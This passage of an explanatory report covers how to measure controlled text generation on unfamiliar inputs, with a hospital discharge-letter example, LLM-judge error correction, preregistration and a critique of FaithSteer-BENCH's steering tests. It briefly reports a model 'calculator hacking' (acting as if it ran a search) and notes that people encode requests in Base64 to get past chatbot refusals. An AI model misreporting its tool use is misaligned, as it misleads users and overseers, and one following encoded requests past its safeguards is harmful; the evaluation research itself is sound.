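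Scores for required keywords also depend on how they are counted, even though a simple program can check whether each word appears. Each request in the comparison listed four words. BOLT included at least one in 99% of its outputs and all four in 26.7%. Its overall score, an average of four ways of counting, was 64.1%. For a discharge letter that has to name four medicines, only the 26.7% would matter.

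### How an evaluator goes wrong

An evaluator may be trained on the same data as the control method. If both learned from film reviews that "gripping" is praise, the method will favour the word and the evaluator will classify "a gripping pain in the chest" as positive. Because the method searches for text that its own classifier scores highly, it tends to find that classifier's mistakes, and a second classifier with the same training data will probably share many of them. This is a risk in toxicity research, where, as Ashok and Póczos point out, almost everyone uses classifiers trained on comments from a single public competition.

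Lorandi and Belz used three classifiers per attribute to reduce this risk, but the three were not independent. Two of the sentiment classifiers were trained on SST-2, and all three topic classifiers on AG News, a collection of news articles. This overlap can affect how systems rank. On sentiment, GeDi scored higher than Prior CTG with both SST-2 classifiers but lower with the third, a DeBERTa model trained on Yelp reviews. GeDi scored 95.0% and 97.6% with the SST-2 classifiers and 81.0% with the Yelp one, while Prior CTG scored between 92.3% and 92.8% with all three.

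It's unclear which result is right. DeBERTa missed 27% of the positive texts in a test on Yelp reviews, so it may have misclassified some of GeDi's successes. The classifier also came from the paper that introduced Prior CTG, and may favor that system's output. Human labels for a few hundred of the texts would probably have shown which result was right.

Evaluators also reward surface cues. The reading-grade formula does so by design, and language models used as evaluators do so more subtly. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that these models can score a polished answer above one that follows the instructions better, and that they tend to give higher scores to text they would have been likely to produce themselves. A model from the same family as the one under test is therefore a poor choice of evaluator.

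Finally, an evaluator can become less accurate when the kind of text changes. Perspective API, for example, agreed less with people on templated prompts. Ashok and Póczos note that such a shift almost always occurs in work on sentiment control, where researchers train classifiers on film reviews and apply them to continuations of chat or news.

These weaknesses may help explain why the two comparisons conflict. Lorandi and Belz used classifiers as evaluators and found that the best specialised methods beat prompting. Ashok and Póczos used human raters and found the opposite. When they simply asked the chat version of Mistral for a positive continuation, its text got an average rating of 8.11, compared with 7.53 for the best specialised method on the same model and 8.04 for text that Ashok had written. This would be expected if classifiers rate text from specialised methods more favourably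 than people do. But the two studies also used different models and methods, so the evaluators may not be the main reason for the conflict.

### Large models as judges

Many developers now use a judge model, a large language model that takes the request and the output and assesses whether the output meets a requirement. A judge doesn't need a labelled training set for each new attribute, which is especially useful for attributes like "reassuring but not misleading". Several 2026 studies tested how well judges do this in English, with mixed results.

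Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEval*, assembled 3,486 checks of a single requirement, such as a tone, a format or a piece of content. They had four judge models check a much larger collection and discarded every case on which all four agreed on the first pass. If the four agreed after a second, closer look, the case went into an easy set. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, decided the correct label for the rest, and the cases on which they agreed became the hard set. The table gives balanced accuracy on the hard set. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on requirements that the output met and its accuracy on those the output did not meet, so guessing scores 50%.

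| Judge | Balanced accuracy, hard set (%) |
|---|---|
| o3 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.3 |
| GPT-4o | 56.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7 |

GPT-4o, which many benchmarks have used as a judge, did little better than guessing on the hard set, although it reached 84.4% on the easy set. The hard set exaggerates the problem because it contains only cases on which other judges had already disagreed. o3 also had an advantage because it helped set the labels. Human annotators agreed with the labels on 85% of a sample, so small differences near the top of the table mean very little.

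How developers use a judge matters about as much as which judge they choose. GPT-4.1 had a balanced accuracy of 63.4% when it checked a whole list of requirements at once without writing out its reasoning, and 82.2% when it took one requirement at a time and wrote out its reasoning first. In another test, Pan and colleagues had three judges score the same answers. With the first, quicker procedure, GPT-4o found that the answers met 80% of the requirements, while GPT-5.1 found that they met 55%. With the second procedure, the judges' scores ranged from 62% to 74%. A developer who used the quicker procedure could therefore raise a reported control score by 25 points just by changing the judge.

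MCJudgeBench shows that a judge's overall accuracy can mislead. Human annotators marked 555 of its 653 requirements as met, 65 as not met and 33 as partly met. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the right label 82.8% of the time, GPT-5.2 80.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85.8%. A judge that always answered "met" would have scored 85.0%. The three models were more useful than that because they found some of the failures, but they were much worse at recognising failures than successes. They also labelled partly met requirements as "met" more often than as "partly met".

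Judges are also inconsistent. When Lee, Koh and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 the same questions five times, with reasoning enabled and some randomness in its output, it changed its answer at least once for 14.7% of the requirements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 5.2%. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that taking a majority vote over several runs helps, though each extra run helps less, and that even the strongest judges still make many errors on detailed requirements. Voting can remove random errors, but not errors a judge makes every time.

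*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, reached an agreement of 0.82 with human experts on whether answers complied with semantic, business and legal constraints. Newer models probably judge better than any of those tested here. But a single agreement figure, like a single accuracy figure, doesn't show how many failures a judge misses, which is the most important number for the hospital.

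### Correcting for the evaluator's errors

If the hospital knows how often its evaluator is wrong, it can correct the reported failure rate. Let f be the true share of letters that fail and p the share that the evaluator flags. The evaluator's sensitivity, s, is the share of failing letters that it flags. Its specificity, c, is the share of acceptable letters that it passes. The flagged letters consist of real failures and false alarms:

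p = s × f + (1 − c) × (1 − f)

Solving for f gives

f = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives an equivalent formula for failure rates. The correction works only if s + c is greater than 1, meaning the judge flags failing letters more often than acceptable ones.

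Suppose 2% of the letters fail, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. Out of 1,000 letters, 20 fail, and the judge flags 18 of them along with 49 of the 980 acceptable letters. It reports a failure rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. The correction gives (0.067 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.02, the true rate.

A new ward then joins, with unfamiliar abbreviations. The failure rate doubles to 4%, and the judge's sensitivity falls to 0.50 because it misses many of the new errors. Out of 1,000 letters, 40 fail. The judge flags 20 of those and 48 of the 960 acceptable ones, so the reported failure rate is 6.8%. Anyone watching that rate would conclude that nothing had changed. The correction would not help, because with the old sensitivity it gives 2.1%, about half the true rate.

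The formula is still valid when only the failure rate changes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues showed this in simulations, and *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirmed it, with an average bias below 0.007 as the share of correct answers varied. But both analyses assume that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which may not be true when new inputs bring new kinds of failure. In practice, researchers often have to assume this without testing it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured GPT-5.4's sensitivity (0.871) and specificity (0.968) on 164 labelled pairs of items from scientific reviews, then applied the correction to 65,704 pairs, acknowledging that this assumes constant error rates.

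Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested that assumption on multiple-choice biology questions. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote out their reasoning, and a judge, Mistral Large, decided whether the reasoning led to the right answer. The judge accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct reasoning but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Gemma was the better model by 4.8 percentage points, but the raw judgments put it 12.7 points behind. Applying the correction with error rates measured only on Qwen's answers made the error much larger, putting Gemma 33 points behind with a confidence interval entirely below zero.

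The judge was very poor at this task, which magnified the error. Fiedler derives a formula that shows how. If sensitivity changes by Δs and specificity by Δc after the hospital has measured them, the corrected failure rate will be wrong by

(f × Δs − (1 − f) × Δc) / (s + c − 1)

where s and c are the old values and f is the new failure rate. The denominator is small for a poor judge, so any change has a large effect. In the example of the new ward, the error is 0.04 × (−0.40) / 0.85, or about −1.9 percentage points, which is the difference between 4% and 2.1%.

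When failures are rare, a change in specificity affects the corrected rate more than an equal change in sensitivity, because specificity applies to nearly all of the letters. If the judge had kept its sensitivity of 0.90 in the new ward but its specificity had fallen from 0.95 to 0.93, the corrected rate would have been 6.3% instead of 4%. That two-point fall would have caused a larger error than a forty-point fall in sensitivity.

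Even stable error rates are hard to measure precisely enough. Suppose the hospital estimates specificity from 200 acceptable letters and then runs the judge on 5,000 others. If the true failure rate is 2%, the 95% confidence interval for the corrected rate runs from zero to more than 5%. Reaching a margin of one percentage point would take human labels for roughly 7,200 acceptable letters. Clinicians could reach the same margin by reading a random sample of about 750 letters and counting the failures. Lee, Zeng and colleagues found something similar on Chatbot Arena, a large collection of human votes on chatbot answers. None of the seven judges, once corrected, gave more precise results than using the same number of human labels directly, although one judge did on an easier benchmark.

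### What a trustworthy measurement needs

The hospital's evaluator should be trained on different data than its control method, and a judge should come from a different model family than the tool that writes the letters. Using several evaluators is better than using one only if they tend to make different mistakes. The hospital can check this by looking at letters on which people and the evaluators disagree, to see whether the evaluators all miss the same failures.

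People also need to label letters from each new ward or source, including letters that the judge passed, because reviewing only flagged letters cannot reveal failures that the judge missed. In the example above, the judge passed 933 letters before the new ward joined, of which two were failures, and 932 afterwards, of which 20 were failures. A clinician who read 300 passed letters would expect to find fewer than one failure before the ward joined and about six afterwards. This sample would probably have revealed the change, even though the reported rate barely moved. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, and saying whether the labels came from the system under test or from another one.

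The labels should also record whether each letter met every requirement at once. Fluency needs a separate check, since a control method can damage it without lowering the control score. When Ashok and Póczos had people rate the two separately on the sentiment task, a method called AIR lowered the fluency of Mistral's text from 7.60 to 6.63 without making it more positive. Automatic fluency scores are less dependable than human ratings. In Lorandi and Belz's topic test, CTRL scored best on SLOR, which measures how probable a text is under a language model after adjusting for how common its words are. But CTRL's text was extremely repetitive, with only 8.5% of its three-word sequences distinct, compared with 89.1% for GeDi. Automatic scores can also disagree with each other. With no examples in its prompt, Falcon ranked fifth of 13 entries for sentiment on SLOR but eleventh on perplexity, the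 more common measure.

Neither of these comparisons checked whether the text kept the meaning of a source, because the systems only continued an opening phrase. For a discharge letter, this is the most important check. The hospital would have to compare every medicine, dose and warning with the original letter. A judge model could do much of that work, but the hospital would need to measure how often it catches a missing warning, using letters in which clinicians had already found the omissions.

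## How should a claimed gain in control be tested on unfamiliar inputs?

No settled standard exists for testing a claimed gain in control on unfamiliar inputs. The US standards agency, NIST, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 call for comments on a draft, that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge". The best-practice document that NAAIMES (2026) published through Singapore's AI safety institute does not cover how to build an evaluation or interpret the results. But recent studies supply most parts of a workable protocol.

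Suppose the hospital's developers have a new control method that they want to offer to other wards. On letters from general medicine, it raises the share that are written at a sixth-grade reading level and keep every medicine and warning from 60% to 90%. They could test it in this order.

1. Write down the claim and its operating conditions: the wards, languages, model version and settings, and what counts as a success.
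2. List the changes that the tool will meet in real use, and collect letters that contain them.
3. Hold out whole wards, topics, languages and combinations of attributes, so that the developers never see them.
4. Choose the strength of the control method on separate letters, then freeze it.
5. Set the pass marks before anybody scores a test letter.
6. Run the new method, the uncontrolled model and a plain prompt on the same letters.
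7. Compare the results letter by letter.
8. Report the worst ward as well as the average.

### Choosing the test inputs

Recent inputs are usually the best guide to the inputs a model will see next. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They then compared the rate of misbehaviour in those replies with the rate after release. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, the replayed conversations predicted the direction of change 92% of the time. Prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before predicted it 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

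The study measured misbehaviour rather than control, but its lesson about sampling should also apply to control. The hospital should draw letters at random from each ward's recent output, and test any collection of awkward letters separately. It should run both tests on the live system, with the real template and length limit. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test set-up and the product, and fewer to changes in what users asked.

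Some shifts are easy to forget because each sentence looks normal. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) identifies very long inputs and conversations with many turns as known problems for language models. The hospital's equivalent is a letter written after a three-month stay.

Developers can also measure how different the new inputs are. Seegmiller and Preum used MAUVE, a score that is lower the more two collections of text differ. It averaged 0.54 for prompts from different periods and 0.05 for prompts from different places. If letters from a "new" ward differ from the old ward's letters no more than two random halves of the old ward's letters differ from each other, a good result on the new ward is weak evidence about unfamiliar letters.

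Fomin's probes looked nearly perfect until they were tested on whole datasets that had been held out. *RepBench* (2026), a collection of data for reading and steering model activations, includes a check for whether a result transfers beyond the datasets it came from. In the hospital, a ward that supplied examples for the prompt can't also be a test ward. Some attribute combinations also need to be held out, and Zhong and colleagues showed that it matters which ones.

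Tests should also vary the wording of the request. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking that an improvement survives reasonable paraphrases of the instruction. If a method works for "write at a sixth-grade level" but fails for "write so that an eleven-year-old can follow", it has learned to respond to a particular phrase rather than to control reading level.

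### Frozen settings and fair baselines

Most control methods have a strength setting, and turning it up usually brings more of the desired attribute and more side effects. If developers retune the strength for each new kind of input, their results won't show how the tool performs in use, where the strength stays fixed. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, chose one strength for each method on English prompts and kept it for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. They used the same English prompts to choose the strength and to measure the English score, which they acknowledge may be optimistic. An inflated English gain would make the share retained in the other languages look too small. Choosing the strength on a separate set of English prompts would have avoided this problem.

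The rule for choosing the final settings also needs to be fixed in advance. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, studied programs that write many candidate prompts and keep the best. They simulated that choice repeatedly on one task, and the share of choices that led to a significant improvement on the test fell from 75% to zero when they added a penalty for long prompts.

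The uncontrolled model has to run on the test letters too, because if a new ward writes simply, scores there may be high even without the control method. The test also includes a plain prompt because it is a simpler alternative to the control method. Yang and colleagues found that no activation steering method they tested achieved more control than a prompting baseline without also causing more side effects.

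A crude change to the prompt is worth adding as a third baseline when it could produce the same result. Marchenko and Somov wrote eleven one-line edits of their starting prompt that only made the model more or less strict in uncertain cases. An elaborate prompt for detecting abuse then has to do better than telling the model to flag more. For the hospital, this baseline would be an instruction to write short sentences, which would lower the reading grade without making anything clearer.

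Tests should report scores for control together with scores for properties the method was not supposed to change. *AxBench* (2025) rates each output 0, 1 or 2 on the requested concept, instruction following and fluency, then takes the harmonic mean, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé) distinguishes damage to fluency and unrelated abilities from damage to properties closely related to the target. When the target is making a discharge letter easier to read, the related property might be tone, since simplifying the letter can make it falsely reassuring.

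Control can also move a text a long way and still miss the target. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* measures success as the distance from the target before control minus the distance after it. If the target is grade 6, a letter that goes from grade 11 to grade 3 moves eight grades but improves by only two, because it started five grades from the target and ended three away.

Testing both models on the same letters allows a paired comparison, which is more precise. Suppose the uncontrolled model succeeds on 140 of 200 letters from a new ward and the controlled one succeeds on 160. If each model had been given a different set of letters, the 95% confidence interval for the ten-point gain would run from about 1.6 to 18.4 points. If both were given the same letters, and control fixed 30 and spoiled 10, the interval would narrow to about 4 to 16 points. The paired comparison also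 identifies the ten letters that control spoiled, which a clinician should read.

### Raw retention and gain retention

Control raised success from 60% to 90% on the familiar letters. Suppose it raises success from 70% to 80% on letters from new wards. There are two common ways to measure how much of the gain carried over.

Raw retention divides the controlled scores: 80 / 90 = 89%.

Gain retention divides the improvements over the uncontrolled model: (80 − 70) / (90 − 60) = 10 / 30 = 33%.

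Both figures are correct. A patient in a new ward is nearly as likely to get a good letter as a patient in the old one, but the control method contributes much less to that result. A hospital that saw only the 89% figure might pay for a method that adds little in the new wards.

Control reduced failures by less in the new wards partly because 70% of the letters there were already fine without it, which left less room to improve. But the method also worked less well there, even allowing for the easier letters. On familiar letters, it cut failures from 40% to 10%, removing three quarters of them. In the new wards, it cut them from 30% to 20%, removing only a third.

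Yang and colleagues use gain retention for their cross-language tests because a raw score can reflect how well the uncontrolled model handles each language. However, gain retention can be high even when control often fails. If a new ward's letters were very hard and control raised success from 20% to 50%, the same 30-point gain as on familiar letters, gain retention would be 100%, but half the letters would still fail. The ratio is also unstable when the gain on familiar inputs is small. A method that gains two points on familiar inputs and six on unfamiliar ones has a gain retention of 300%, which is probably noise. Yang and colleagues exclude methods from their cross-language table if the English gain was below 0.1 on a scale that goes up to 2.

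The simplest safeguard is to publish all four success rates. Anyone can then work out either ratio, and can see when neither means much.

### Reporting the worst group

The average score can rise while the results for one group of inputs, such as one ward's letters, get worse, so the report should also include the lowest group score. However, that score is more misleading than it looks. Marchenko and Somov show this with prompts for classifying text. Classifying text is simpler than writing it, but the same statistics apply.

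When many prompts are tested, the best one's gain may be due to luck. On comments that mention eight identity groups, the best of 36 prompts raised the worst group's score by 1.9 percentage points. To estimate what luck alone would produce, the researchers drew 4,000 new test sets from the original by sampling with replacement. For each new set, they subtracted each prompt's observed gain on the original set from its resampled gain, so that no prompt was truly better than the starting one, and recorded the largest gain left. These largest gains averaged 2.7 points, more than the winning prompt's 1.9.

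The worst-scoring group can also change. In a test of toxicity detection in six languages, Amharic started lowest at 72.1%. One prompt raised its score by 6.1 points, a significant improvement. But German slipped slightly and became the new minimum, so the worst-group score rose by only 2.4 points, which was not significant. Reporting only the minimum would have hidden Amharic's improvement. The gain for the group that started lowest is always at least as large as the gain in the minimum, and can be larger, so it makes sense to report both.

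The number of groups also affects whether a gain is significant. On a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, 17 of 22 prompts were significantly better than the starting prompt over the whole test. When Marchenko and Somov split the same examples at random into ten groups and looked at the lowest-scoring group, none of the 22 prompts was significantly better. A hospital that divides 500 letters among 25 wards will have the same problem. It should name a few groups in advance and make sure each has enough letters.

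Even a gain that passes these tests may hold for only one model. On Google's Gemma 3 12B, four prompts significantly helped the group that had started out worst. When Marchenko and Somov ran the same prompts on two other models of similar accuracy, no gain held in any of the eight comparisons, and three turned into significant losses. Four prompts is a small sample, but the result is a good reason to include the model version in the claim. The extra check cost less than $2.50 per benchmark.

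### Setting the pass marks first

After the results are known, almost any outcome can look like a success by some standard. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) guards against this by recording the predictions, the pass and fail criteria, the exact prompts and the scoring scripts in a file that is locked before any data exist. If the researchers later find a flaw in a criterion, they leave the original file unchanged.

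Recording predictions before testing can matter a lot, even in careful work. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) fixed every setting on development data, recorded thirteen expected outcomes, and then scored the test data once. Nine outcomes matched. Of the 18 predictions Marchenko and Somov registered for their later studies, five held, four held in part and nine failed, even though they had long worked with these measurements. Without the record, some of the misses would have been easy to explain away.

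A study that departs from its planned analysis should report the result under both the original and the revised rule. The plan for *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of harmful omissions in medical answers, was to exclude empty replies, but the final analysis counted GPT-5.2's as harmful omissions. The paper's table of departures from the plan also gives the result under the original rule, where the hypothesis held for five of six models.

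For a tool built on a vendor's model, the hospital can also commit to a test before the next model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) committed to its data, settings and thresholds on March 25, 2026, then ran the test on six models released afterwards, so nobody could have tuned the test to suit them.

### FaithSteer-BENCH

In *FaithSteer-BENCH* (March 2026), Ding, Hu and colleagues combined several of these steps into a single test of activation steering at one layer of the model. They compared four ways of finding the steering vector. CAA averages the differences between activations for paired texts with and without the desired behaviour. PCA and TopPC use the direction in which activations vary most. ITI trains a linear classifier to tell the two kinds of activation apart and steers in the direction that separates them.

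Ding and colleagues tested six open models with 2 to 13 billion parameters on eight behaviours, such as refusing requests, choosing short-sighted rewards and cooperating with other AI systems. Every test question had two options. The main score was the average probability the model gave to the target option, so guessing would score about 0.5. They chose the layer and strength on separate data, kept them fixed, and set three criteria that had to be met.

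- **Control.** On ordinary inputs, the score must be at least 0.70 and at least 0.15 above the unsteered model's. Accuracy must rise by at least five points, and the effect must not vary much between questions.
- **Preserved ability.** Average accuracy on four unrelated benchmarks may fall by two points at most.
- **Robustness.** Under each of six stresses, the model must keep at least 80% of its ordinary score. One failure is enough to fail the gate.

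In one stress test, the researchers computed the vector from a tenth of the data. In the others, they changed the question by giving the model a role to play, ordering it to take a certain standpoint, relabelling the options from A and B to 1 and 2, translating the question into Chinese, or encoding it in Base64. Base64 writes data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols, so "hello" becomes "aGVsbG8=".

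The paper applied all six stresses only to CAA and ITI, and only for refusal on four models. The table gives their scores. Its last column, which is not from the paper, shows the retention a model would have if it guessed under stress and scored exactly 0.5.

| Model | Method | Unsteered | Steered | Worst score under stress | Retention | Retention from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | CAA | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 66% | 65% |
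| Llama-2-7B | ITI | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 66% | 65% |
| Llama-2-13B | CAA | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 64% | 67% |
| Llama-2-13B | ITI | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 65% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CAA | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 76% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ITI | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 75% | 77% |
| Gemma-7B | CAA | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 83% | 86% |
| Gemma-7B | ITI | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 72% | 78% |

All eight configurations failed the control gate. ITI on Gemma failed despite raising accuracy from 32% to 74%, because its score stayed under 0.70 and varied too much between questions. CAA passed the ability gate on every model, while ITI lost between 5 and 11 points and failed it on every model. Only CAA on Gemma passed the robustness gate.

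That single pass is an artefact of the metric. The robustness gate uses raw retention, which can't fall very far on a two-option question because guessing scores about 0.5. Llama-2-7B's drop from 0.77 to 0.51 counts as 66% retained, but measured from the guessing level, it kept only 0.01 out of 0.27, or 4%. Any method with an ordinary score below 0.625 can fall all the way to guessing and still keep more than 80%. CAA on Gemma passed with a worst score of 0.48 because its ordinary score was only 0.58, the lowest in the table, which left it little control to lose.

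Calculating gain retention, the share of the steering gain that remains under stress, requires the unsteered model's score under the same stress. The appendix tables give stressed scores only for the steered models, so readers can't tell whether the steering stopped working or the model could no longer interpret the question correctly.

With Base64, loss of understanding seems the more likely explanation. Ding and colleagues tested two behaviours this way, and all sixteen configurations across the two had accuracies between 42% and 50%, whatever they had scored before. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024) found that Llama 2 7B failed every time at using Base64, and *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) found small open models saying they had decoded a message and then answering a different question. Ding and colleagues also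 found that steering shifted Llama-2-13B's activations in a more consistent direction under Base64 than before, even as the score collapsed. They conclude that a coherent internal shift does not guarantee control. That may be so, but the shift might also become more consistent if the model barely distinguishes between encoded questions.

A smaller problem affects one of the paper's main examples, the drop in Llama-2-7B's hallucination score under Base64. The model's ordinary hallucination results match its results for another behaviour in every cell, for the unsteered model and all four methods. This is probably a copying error, so the size of the drop is unreliable. The refusal results don't have this problem, but nearly all their accuracies are multiples of two points, which suggests the test used only about 50 questions.

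The two-option format is also a limitation, because a model can pick the right option and still write the wrong thing. *FaithSteer-BENCH* follows the general set-up of *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025), which also scored answers that models wrote freely.

Most of the steering gains were modest even on the control gate, which compares steered and unsteered models properly, so these criticisms of the test don't imply that the steering methods are good. The design also has many merits. It uses one frozen steering strength, applies shared pass marks set on separate data, counts side effects, and bases the result on the worst case. It needs a different formula for robustness and a row for the unsteered model.

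### Realistic shifts and severe ones

Only one of the eight configurations passed the robustness gate, but seven would have passed without Base64. The result therefore depends almost entirely on whether Base64 belongs in the test.

Whether a shift is realistic depends on the operating conditions in the claim. Base64 inputs are unrealistic for the hospital, because no doctor will write a discharge letter in Base64. They are realistic for a public chatbot that has to refuse dangerous requests, because people who want to get past the controls try exactly this sort of thing. The role-playing stress test is odd under almost any conditions, since its prompt tells the model that it is taking part in an evaluation of steering vectors.

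The mild stresses may be more informative. When Ding and colleagues relabelled the options from A and B to 1 and 2, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B with CAA fell from 82% to 56%. Users make changes like this every day without noticing. Raw retention on the probability score was still 92%, so the gate did not detect the drop. The same configuration was 58% accurate in Chinese. Again, there is no unsteered score to compare with, and the relabelling may have lowered the model's accuracy regardless of steering.

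Severe tests are still useful because a random sample of ordinary letters will contain very few of the rare cases that could kill somebody. Williams and colleagues recommend keeping severe tests for such risks. But the two kinds of result shouldn't be averaged together. Ordinary letters give an estimate of how often the tool will fail, while severe tests show how it fails and roughly under what conditions. A 40% failure rate on letters chosen for their difficulty doesn't show how many patients will get a bad one.

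### No list of shifts is complete

A critic could still object that the hospital can test only the changes it thinks of. In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) divide any shift into a part that developers can observe and adjust for and a part that they can't. The usual corrections deal only with the observable part. For example, the hospital might match two wards on diagnosis, length and reading level but never record that one of them keeps its warnings in an attached table.

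Lin and colleagues offer a partial remedy by bounding how bad performance could get for a given strength of the unobserved differences. Developers can infer that strength if they have labelled examples from the new setting; otherwise they have to assume it. Even then, the bound shows how large an unobserved difference would have to be before the claim failed, and people who know the wards can judge whether that is plausible.

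The hospital can also keep one whole type of input change from the developers until the end. If they prepared for new wards and new wording, the drop in performance on, say, letters from a new records system gives a rough idea of the effect an unforeseen change might have. The hospital can also write down the failure rate it expects in each ward before each month begins, then compare it with the actual rate afterwards.

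Williams and colleagues forecast how common each kind of misbehaviour would be in GPT-5.4. Overall, their forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model, though they were more accurate than that assumption where the rate really changed. Their largest error was for "calculator hacking", where the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2.

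Because of this objection, no amount of testing can support a general claim that a control method is "robust to distribution shift". The objection is much weaker against a claim about four named wards, one model version and letters in English, provided that the hospital keeps checking its forecasts and withdraws the claim when they go badly wrong.

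## Which control methods have held up when inputs changed?

No control method has kept its full effect on every kind of changed input researchers have tested. Constrained decoding comes closest because it enforces its rule on any input, but it only works for formal rules. Prompting usually works well on changed inputs when the request stays the same, but less well when the request is of a new kind. Activation steering has the most mixed record. It kept almost all of its effect in some tests and had no visible effect in others.

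### Activation steering

Activation steering changes a model's activations h at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the steering vector, a list of numbers as long as h, and α is the strength. The most common way to compute v, from paired texts, is CAA (contrastive activation addition), which *FaithSteer-BENCH* also tested:

v = average of (h with the attribute − h without it)

Suppose the activations had only two numbers, which averaged (3, 1) for easy letters and (2, 5) for hard ones. Then v would be (1, −4), and with α = 0.5 the tool would add (0.5, −2) to the activations as it wrote. It would add the same numbers whether the letter was about the heart or cancer, so the method relies on "easier to read" being the same direction in both.

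Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test of whether steering vectors still work when the prompt changes, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used 40 datasets of two-answer questions, most of them about a single behaviour, such as willingness to accept correction. They measured the model's preference as the difference between the two answers' logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. They then varied the vector's multiplier, α, from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the preference, calling its slope the steerability. A slope of zero means that the vector has no effect, and a negative slope means that it shifts the preference in the opposite direction to the one intended.

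When instructions encouraging or discouraging a behaviour were added to the prompts, the behaviours that had been easiest to steer mostly remained the easiest, with a rank correlation of 0.89 on Llama-2-7B and 0.69 on Qwen-1.5-14B. This is encouraging, but a rank correlation compares only the order, so it would be 1 even if every behaviour had become half as steerable. Average steerability did fall, especially on Qwen.

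Vectors also tended to transfer worse when the unsteered model behaved differently under the two prompts. The correlation was weak, but it is a concern because people often use steering to get behaviour a model doesn't normally show.

Even on familiar prompts, the effect of steering varied greatly from question to question. In several datasets, it shifted answers in the wrong direction on nearly half the questions. Part of the reason was a false cue, the letter of the desired answer. Tan and colleagues had balanced the data so that this letter was equally often A and B, but some vectors still worked better when it was A, and others when it was B.

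In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built steering vectors for 36 behaviours using seven methods and tested them on Llama-2-7B. All seven methods had the desired effect on average, but the vectors had the opposite effect on 29% to 43% of questions, depending on the method. For individual behaviours, that share ranged from 3% to 50%.

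The test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions, so these figures measure reliability on familiar inputs. A question counts as moving the wrong way even if the model's preference for the desired answer falls only slightly, which usually won't change the answer. A vector unrelated to the behaviour would move about half the questions each way, so 50% means no control rather than reversed control.

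The study also found a useful warning sign. Vectors worked better when the differences between the paired activations all pointed in similar directions. They also worked better when the activations with and without the behaviour overlapped little along v. Braun and colleagues measured the overlap with

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²) / 2)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the two averages along v, and σ₊ and σ₋ are the standard deviations. If the averages are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4 and the two groups hardly overlap. If the standard deviations are 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily. Developers can calculate this before the model writes a word. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis on the same experiments, concludes that one straight direction is simply too crude for some behaviours.

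The hospital could compute a vector for each ward and compare their directions, but a difference wouldn't prove that steering will fail. Braun and colleagues built vectors for the same behaviour in seven ways. The vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones), but performed about equally well.

### When the model has to write its own answer

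*Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (Hao, Panda and colleagues, 2025) built vectors for Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters from two-option questions, which are an easy test of control. It then tried the vectors on 540 new questions meant to resemble real use. Some posed a dilemma, and others were open-ended, such as whether leaders should centralise decisions in a crisis.

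On held-out questions from the original datasets, steering worked up to a strength of about 2 on the smaller model and 6 on the larger one, and higher strengths made answers worse. On the new questions, steering had no obvious effect at any strength. The measure was a behaviour score multiplied by a coherence score, both from Llama 3 70B.

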